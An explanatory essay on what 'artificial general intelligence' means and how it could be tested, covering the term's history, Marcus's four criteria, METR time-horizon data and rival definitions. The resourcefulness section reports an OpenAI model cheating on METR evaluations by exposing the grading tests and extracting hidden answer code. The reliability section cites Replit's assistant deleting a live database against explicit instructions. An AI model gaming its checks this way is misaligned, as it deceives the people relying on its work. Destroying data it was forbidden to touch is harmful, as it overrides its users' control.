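# Operationalising artificial general intelligence: definitions, fixed tests and the Strong Story Hypothesis

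## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and why must it be operationalised?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence as broad as a human's. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek say they are trying to build AGI, and investors, regulators and forecasters use the term too, but not all in the same sense. Some people mean a machine that could learn any job, some mean one that already outperforms most workers, and a few apply the term to chatbots released several years ago.

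A prediction from 2022 shows the trouble this causes. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said he expected to see AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry's claims, offered to bet against him. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus gave several reasons for doubting the date, including Musk's record on self-driving cars. Musk had said in 2015 that they were two years away and had kept promising them every year since. Marcus's last reason was that the term AGI is "pretty vague", and he wanted the two of them to turn it into something practical before they bet.

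Suppose that in 2029 a single system writes good software and passes medical examinations but fails to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk and Marcus could both honestly claim to have won, because Musk's prediction of AGI by 2029 does not specify whether AGI includes cooking. Marcus therefore proposed that a machine has AGI if its intelligence is "flexible and general" and it is at least as resourceful and reliable as a human being. Words such as "flexible" also need interpreting, so he added five concrete tests.

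### Narrow and general AI

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, is the standard example of narrow AI. Peter Voss, who runs Aigo.ai, told Intel's InTechnology podcast that the intelligence in the project belonged to the engineers, who worked out how to make a computer play good chess. The program could not play draughts. His example of general AI is a machine that could become a doctor, a researcher or a call-centre operator by learning the work, much as a person does. Voss did not think that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) met this description, because their core training ends before anyone uses them and they cannot absorb new knowledge afterwards.

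Breadth is different from skill. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human but does nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be given almost any task that can be put into words. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), draws this contrast and reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with language models because they were general, even if clumsy. Many people now expect anything called AGI to have superhuman ability. People who require only breadth can therefore disagree with people who also require mastery about whether the same system is AGI.

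### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, about the arms race that might follow if factories and armies could run without people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble the brain.

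Gubrud's definition combines two standards that later writers separate: the machine's own properties (its complexity and speed) and its usefulness (whether it can stand in for people in a mine, a factory or a headquarters). A system could conceivably meet either standard without meeting the other.

AI researchers arrived at the phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

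Voss, however, recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that Voss probably coined the term independently and earlier. These recollections date from long after the event and cannot all be exact. Goertzel's version deserves some extra weight because he was the editor who asked for suggestions, and he credits someone else. On the present evidence, Gubrud used the term first, Legg most likely proposed it for the book, and Goertzel did most to spread it.

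Sources disagree about the dates. Goertzel and Voss say the book was published in 2005, whereas IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the coinage to the middle of the twentieth century, which doesn't match any of the first-hand accounts. That date may come from confusion with "artificial intelligence", a term from the 1950s that, as Brooks observes, researchers adopted quickly without a formal definition.

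The book's editors could have used "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought needlessly insulted the people who had built systems like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel had doubts about this name too, writing that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of the word.

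The name was useful without being precise because it could unite people who would disagree about the details. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers frustrated with single-task projects who wanted to get back to broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took it as an insult because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was wasting their time, although work on such things as games later helped the whole field. Goertzel went on to organise the first AGI conference. By 2011, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling AGI the emerging term of art for "real" AI.

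Early descriptions of AGI covered physical work, such as making coffee or repairing a car. Robots made slow progress in handling objects, and Mitchell notes that common definitions gradually dropped physical work and came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some companies narrowed the scope again, to the economically valuable part of that work. A forecast of AGI from 2005 and one from 2025 may therefore be about different kinds of machines.

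### What it is to operationalise a term

To operationalise a term is to replace it, for some purpose, with observations or tests that decide whether it applies. For example, two people in a room may disagree about whether it is warm but agree that the thermometer reads 19 degrees. They may still disagree about whether to open a window, and the reading leaves out humidity and draughts, which also affect how warm a room feels.

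Poverty is a closer parallel to AGI, because the choice of test is harder and more depends on it. A government might count a household as poor if its income is below 60 per cent of the national median. With a median of 30,000, the line is 18,000, and a household on 17,500 is poor. Anyone with the income figures can check that, and can check next year whether a minister kept a promise to reduce poverty. But if a recession pulls the median down to 28,000, the line drops to 16,800, and the same household on 17,500 no longer counts as poor, even though nothing in its life has improved. The rule also excludes a household on 18,500 with heavy medical debts. The test lets other people check the government's claims about poverty, but its results can fail to reflect the hardship it was supposed to measure.

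Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traces this kind of repair to Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, in which one deliberately replaces a defective everyday concept with a more exact one that suits a stated purpose. AGI is a good candidate for explication. Even a phrase as plain as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices open, namely which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. These choices largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

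The leading measures of AGI do not agree with each other as thermometers do. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one give close readings, which is a good reason to believe that both measure the same thing. Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under definitions that count performance on tasks, but failed under those based on a psychological profile of abilities, on a ladder of capability levels, or on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement. It does show how two people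 could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Alan Turing proposed the field's first operational test before the field had a name. TechRadar's *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity* recounts how in 1950 he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge holds a written conversation, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot reliably tell it from a human being. The judges' answers decide the result, so nobody has to define thinking, and a sceptic can repeat the trial.

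Turing's game is imperfect in the same way as a measure of poverty. A machine that understands very little might fool the judge with jokes and evasions, while one that reasons well in an obviously unhuman style would fail. The game also tests only conversation, so it doesn't directly show whether a machine could run a kitchen. Later researchers proposed many alternatives, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) concludes that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

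### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing systems. In ARC-AGI, for example, which the French computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and then applies the rule to a new grid. Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke is only a list of tasks, because he didn't say how well a machine had to do them.

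Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true or who won a bet, and they are hard to write well. Marcus originally wrote in his letter that Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the five tests. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three. Without that addition, Musk could have won a bet about general intelligence if three separate narrow programs had each passed one test.

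Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A bar examination has reasonable validity for people, since someone who can answer the questions has usually acquired the wider abilities of a lawyer. Mitchell doubts that the same inference holds for a machine, which may get the same score without being able to do what a human with that score could do. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about ARC-AGI, and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València thought it might only be measuring how well a model recognises images.

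Contamination is the presence of test items, or discussion of them, in a system's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than ability. OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but Science News pointed out that OpenAI had helped to fund the benchmark and had access to the problem set while it was developing o3. That access is a reason for caution about the score, though it does not establish that o3 had learned the answers.

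### Meaning, evidence and timing

Arguments about AGI often mix three questions: what the term means, what would show that such a machine exists, and when one will exist. Musk gave a date but didn't answer the other two. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so readers who look up Astra's scores can't tell which of them, if any, Huang and Brockman were relying on.

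Disputes about artificial general intelligence can be about what the term means or about the evidence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the whole internet to learn. Agüera y Arcas sets no such condition. More test results will not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the word should mean. The argument over o3 and FrontierMath was about evidence, and a fresh set of problems that no company had seen would have largely settled it.

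Some government strategies and policies now refer to AGI, and Mitchell warned in Scientific American that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought no single regulation could fit every definition.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which researchers forecast two similar-sounding milestones. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116.

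## What do flexibility, generality, resourcefulness and reliability require of a machine?

The definition that Marcus offered Musk in 2022 requires AGI to be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus dates this wording to May 2023, which is probably a year too late, because his letter to Musk already contains it and has an update from June 2022. He says that he worked out the definition after conversations with Goertzel and Legg, that both of them approved it, and that Voss was content with it too.

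Marcus and Legg later came to disagree about the standard for AGI. In 2023 Legg wrote that AGI was not far off, by which he meant a machine that does better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus replied that this lowered the standard. He argued that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average person. He wanted a machine that does what people ask of it, but can identify the tasks it can't do and declines them. Legg thought that setting a standard most humans would fail only showed how far the field had come.

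Marcus is right that Legg's sentence leaves something out, since a system could beat a typical person on average and still fail erratically or whenever a task looked unfamiliar. But the calculator argument goes beyond Marcus's definition, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's, and humans make mistakes in long multiplication. Legg could have accepted the 2022 wording and written his own in 2023 without changing his mind as much as Marcus suggests.

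### Flexibility

Flexibility is the ability to cope with situations that nobody prepared the machine for. In his letter, Marcus connects it with what he calls the long tail problem. Current techniques handle everyday events well, using the huge amounts of data these supply, but each rare event supplies very little. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which did well in clear weather in Palo Alto and badly in snow. He also cites a Tesla that hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport in 2022 while moving in its "summon" mode. Hardly any driver has encountered a parked jet while driving, but people can work out that they should not drive into one.

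A machine shows flexibility if it handles unusual cases about as well as a person does. An average score can hide a collapse in performance on unusual cases when such cases are rare. Suppose a system handles 99% of ordinary cases correctly but only 20% of unusual ones. Its overall score is 98.2% if one case in a hundred is unusual, but 83.2% if one in five is.

Majumdar (2026) formalises this point in *The Relativity of AGI*. He measures generality as performance over a stated distribution of tasks, in which each task is weighted by how often it comes up. In some groups of tasks, which he calls "cliff sets", performance falls below the required level, and a small change in the weights can make these tasks count. Majumdar argues that an arbitrarily small change can therefore disqualify a system as AGI. If the measure is an average score, this threatens only a system already close to the pass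 mark, since moving 1% of the weight can change the average by at most one percentage point. Larger changes, such as the move from Palo Alto to a snowy city, are a more practical worry.

A machine can be flexible without being general. A good chess program copes with positions that have never occurred before, but it can do nothing else.

### Generality

Marcus wrote in 2023 that generality is "the ability to cope with new things", which is hard to tell apart from flexibility. The two words differ in meaning only if generality means breadth. His letter supports that reading, because it quotes the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who say that the mind has parts and that seeing a colour works differently from planning a holiday or understanding a sentence.

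A machine would show generality if it were a single system that performed competently at tasks with little in common. Evidence against its generality would include very poor performance on an ordinary kind of task, or the discovery that it was a collection of specialist systems. Marcus imagines automating every job in turn, each with its own dedicated program, and says that this would be impressive but not general.

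Generality cannot mean success at every possible task because, as Majumdar points out, some problems have no computable solution. For instance, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. One can exclude such problems by restricting the range of tasks, but then the meaning of "general" depends mostly on which tasks are included.

Current systems are broad but uneven. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scores 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra reaches a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. These gaps are small. Both subjects are work at a computer, so the scores give little idea of how well either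 model would handle physical tasks, such as those in a kitchen.

### Resourcefulness

Marcus does not define resourcefulness in his letter. He comes closest when he remarks that people have many techniques for reasoning with incomplete information. A fair reading is that a resourceful machine finds another way to its goal when the usual method, tool or information is missing, as a cook without a whisk uses a fork. A machine is not resourceful if it stops, or repeats a failing method, until someone supplies the missing step.

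Open-ended work is a good test of this ability because nobody has laid out the method in advance. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, added such work to its tests in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most people could not design a useful AI evaluation either, so the first result shows a gap between the models and experts but doesn't show how the models compare with ordinary people.

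Resourcefulness can also work against reliability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Both methods were ingenious, but someone who had delegated the work would not have received what they asked for.

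### Reliability

Reliability can be measured as the chance of finishing a job without an error. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. A system that is right at 99% of steps therefore finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes about 90% of the time, and to finish 99 jobs in 100 it would need to be right at 99.99% of steps. Real systems depart from this model, doing better if they notice and repair their mistakes and worse if they make more mistakes as a job goes on.

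A success rate also leaves out how a system fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four properties:

- consistency, or whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it still works after a tool fails or a user says "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription";
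- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- safety, or how much harm it does when it breaks a rule.

Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is not enough. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the results across tasks. Two systems that each succeed half the time can have very different scores. If one always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others, its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance at every task, its consistency is 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first system, but has to check everything the second one does.

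Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy over 24 months had brought only small gains in reliability. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their examples of real failures include Replit's AI assistant deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

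A pocket calculator is highly reliable but not flexible, general or resourceful, so reliability alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Marcus's demand that a machine know what it can't do falls under predictability.

### Success at 50% and at 80%

METR publishes the best-known figures on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time skilled people need to do it, not the time the model spends on it. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

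The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model's 50% horizon was more than double that of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

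METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus puts its 50% time horizon at about sixteen hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at roughly four hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | The Decoder |
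| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 4 | Marcus; Naam |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's older set of tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with those for Mythos Preview. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to about three hours (METR, 2026).

The ratios help to explain the failures. If a model made independent slips at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For example, a model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would have an even chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. All three ratios are higher than 3.1, although the measurements are imprecise. This suggests that the models make occasional slips but also cannot do some fairly short tasks at all. METR's data on GPT-5 are consistent with this.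 On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, because the best models solve too many of the hardest ones. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalise mistakes, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people.

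Marcus objects that a chart with a 50% pass mark "does not address reliable performance", and would like to see results at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher pass marks to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Even if METR is right about the trend, Marcus's objection still applies to the definition, because a machine's reliability may be improving quickly and still be far below a person's.

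Evidence from real work suggests lower reliability than the METR charts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. He had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they are far below four hours.

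### Comparable to which human?

Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools. Whether a machine counts as human-level depends on which people it is compared with. An average person can't turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, so a machine that managed one proof in ten would beat the average person and still be useless to a mathematician. Marcus acknowledges that two of the five tests he proposed to Musk are beyond people without training. But no human can match an expert in every field, so a test that required this of a machine would demand more than any person can do.

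METR also had to choose which people to compare machines with. Its human completion times come from professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know little about the particular project when they start, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. Naam cites estimates that someone who knows the work well could be up to ten times faster, finishing a task that takes METR's contractors four hours in as little as 24 minutes.

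Tools and colleagues matter as much as training for reliability. If a person gets 99% of steps right and a colleague catches nine in ten of the errors, together they get 99.9% right. On a 100-step job, that raises the chance of a flawless result from 37% to 90%. Much of what we call human reliability comes from such help, so a fair comparison has to specify whether the person works alone and whether the machine may also have a checker.

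Some evidence suggests that skilled people are also unreliable on these tasks. For most tasks, METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A task that people often fail is harder than the successful times suggest, so a model that completes it deserves more credit. This is one blogger's reanalysis, and the contractors were new to the work and told to finish quickly, so they probably failed more often than they would in their own jobs. Even so, a model's 50% horizon should not be compared with a hypothetical person who always succeeds.

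Engineers often hold machines to standards no person could meet. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. Marcus appeals to similar expectations in his calculator argument. These expectations may be reasonable for a product, but a machine can be "comparable to human" without meeting them.

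### Applying the definition to a real case

OpenAI's research agents are a good test case for these criteria. They handle a range of research work, which is some evidence of generality, but all of it is done on a computer at one company. The drop from 79% to 25% between kinds of task could mean that the agents lack flexibility, or only that writing serving code is harder. Judging whether 46% is reliable enough requires knowing how often a person would finish the same tasks in the same time, and deciding whether that person should be a specialist or a new colleague. Marcus's sentence does not settle any of these questions.

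The definition is better at ruling machines out than at showing that they have AGI. A machine must have all four qualities, so it is ruled out if it clearly falls short in any one of them of every human who could reasonably be chosen for comparison. This excludes Deep Blue and the pocket calculator. To conclude that a machine does have AGI, someone must first choose the tasks, the people to compare it with, the tools and the pass mark, and two people who accept the definition can choose differently.

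## How do rival definitions differ in what they count as success?

Other definitions specify some of what Marcus's definition leaves open, and they measure success differently. Some use results, such as rewards earned in simulated worlds or paid work done. Others use how quickly a machine learns, or how closely its abilities match those of an educated adult.

### Reward in every possible environment

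Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They condensed what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with.

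At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

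Legg and Hutter then turn the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
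- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has about one in a million.

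There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

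The formula gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which earns a high reward in chess but almost none in other environments. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats them would score higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the best expected reward.

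Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Researchers can find shorter and shorter programs, but they cannot know in general whether they have found the shortest. Some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which, so a shorter program that appears to be stuck might still produce the right output.

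Legg and Hutter answer that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the idea cleanly and accept that any test will be imperfect. A practical test could sample a large number of simulated environments and replace K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

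A more damaging objection is that the score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more formally of "reference machine", because that choice affects how long a program is. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice mattered little. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

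The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. Any suitable programming language can be modified so that the one-digit program "1" produces the game of chess and every other program must begin with "0". Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most one half. If Deep Blue nearly always wins at chess, it scores about 0.5 or more, while an agent that always loses at chess but is superb at everything else scores at most 0.5.

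In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved the general result that intelligence by this definition is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that allowing only natural machines, such as those that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, would still require somebody to choose the standard machine.

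Some critics also reject the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that they don't know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. This is a further difficulty for a dispute about AGI, because without a human score the formula cannot show that a machine has reached human level.

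### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, does not count skill alone as success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can also obtain skill by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited training data. Either method can produce a system that excels at a known task but cannot learn anything else.

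Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases his formula as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them. He also accounts for how much the new situations differ from anything the system has met before.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. The first needs 20 practice games and the second needs 20,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first uses experience a thousand times more efficiently, although someone watching them play afterwards would see no difference. If the first program's developers had given it a strategy guide, its 20 games would be much less impressive.

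Efficiency has to be measured over some range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the range that people can handle. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can usually run, swim and climb, so we can speak of general fitness, but nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that universal intelligence is an unsound goal, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale. In his view, general intelligence comes in degrees and always relates to a range of tasks.

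A fair test would also give people and machines the same starting knowledge. Chollet would allow only what humans appear to be born with: the knowledge that objects persist and move as wholes and that some are agents with goals, and a basic sense of number and geometry. Test questions should not use language or learned concepts such as "cat". This is why ARC-AGI consists of coloured grids.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, give another reason to separate learning from knowledge. Failing to answer questions about a subject she has never encountered does not make an adult unintelligent. When a machine fails the same questions, we cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability or has never seen the material.

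Chollet's definition is hard to apply. Measuring how efficiently a commercial language model learned something requires knowing what it learned from, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that the training data are neither public nor fixed. The comparison with humans is also uncertain because, as Chollet accepts, psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate.

The definition may also be too narrow. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An elderly judge may learn a new card game slowly and still give excellent advice. Conversely, a machine might learn extremely efficiently but be unable to do any useful work when tested, because nobody has taught it anything yet. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They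 would call an agent intelligent if it succeeded in a vast range of environments, even if it did so by looking up its answers in an enormous table.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment while it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) traces this working definition to 1995. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that the quoted phrase imposes three conditions. The system must be finite, with limited memory and processing time; open, meaning that its developers did not specify its tasks in advance; and able to work in real time.

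A nurse on a busy emergency ward works under all three conditions. She has more patients than she can examine thoroughly, the next one may have a complaint she has never seen, and she can't postpone a decision until she has read the literature. She draws on past cases to guess what is likely and decides whom to see first. This is roughly what Wang means by adaptation, which involves using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. By contrast, a program that sorts a list of names by a proven method, with all the memory and time it needs, is not using intelligence in his sense.

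Legg and Hutter regard AIXI as the perfect theoretical intelligence, and it gets the highest possible score on their formula, but Wang's conditions rule it out. Although AIXI knows nothing about its environment at the start, it has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what is worth thinking about, which Wang sees as the problem intelligence exists to solve.

The two definitions also treat failure differently. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), adaptation in Wang's sense refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system can make the fullest use of what it has and still fail. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't penalise bad luck either, because it counts expected reward, but an agent that keeps failing in most environments scores low.

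*A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* finds that Wang's definition can indicate whether a system is intelligent, but that problems arise when it is used to measure how intelligent the system is. A house cat rightly qualifies because it is finite, faces situations nobody planned and has to act in time, but the definition includes no scale that would place the cat below a nurse. Someone betting on the arrival of human-level intelligence would need to add a scale.

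### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is closer to what investors and employees want to know, and people can check parts of it against wages, contracts and staffing. Learning quickly or thinking as people do does not count towards success under this definition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that companies and venture capitalists favour such definitions because they want measures that show a return on investment.

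A definition that requires a machine to outperform people at "most" work needs to specify whether work is measured by pay or by number of workers. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 clean, build and care for people, earning 20,000 each, and 40 work at desks, earning 60,000 each. Desk work accounts for 67% of pay but only 40% of workers, so a machine that outperforms people at all the desk work and nothing else would be AGI if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

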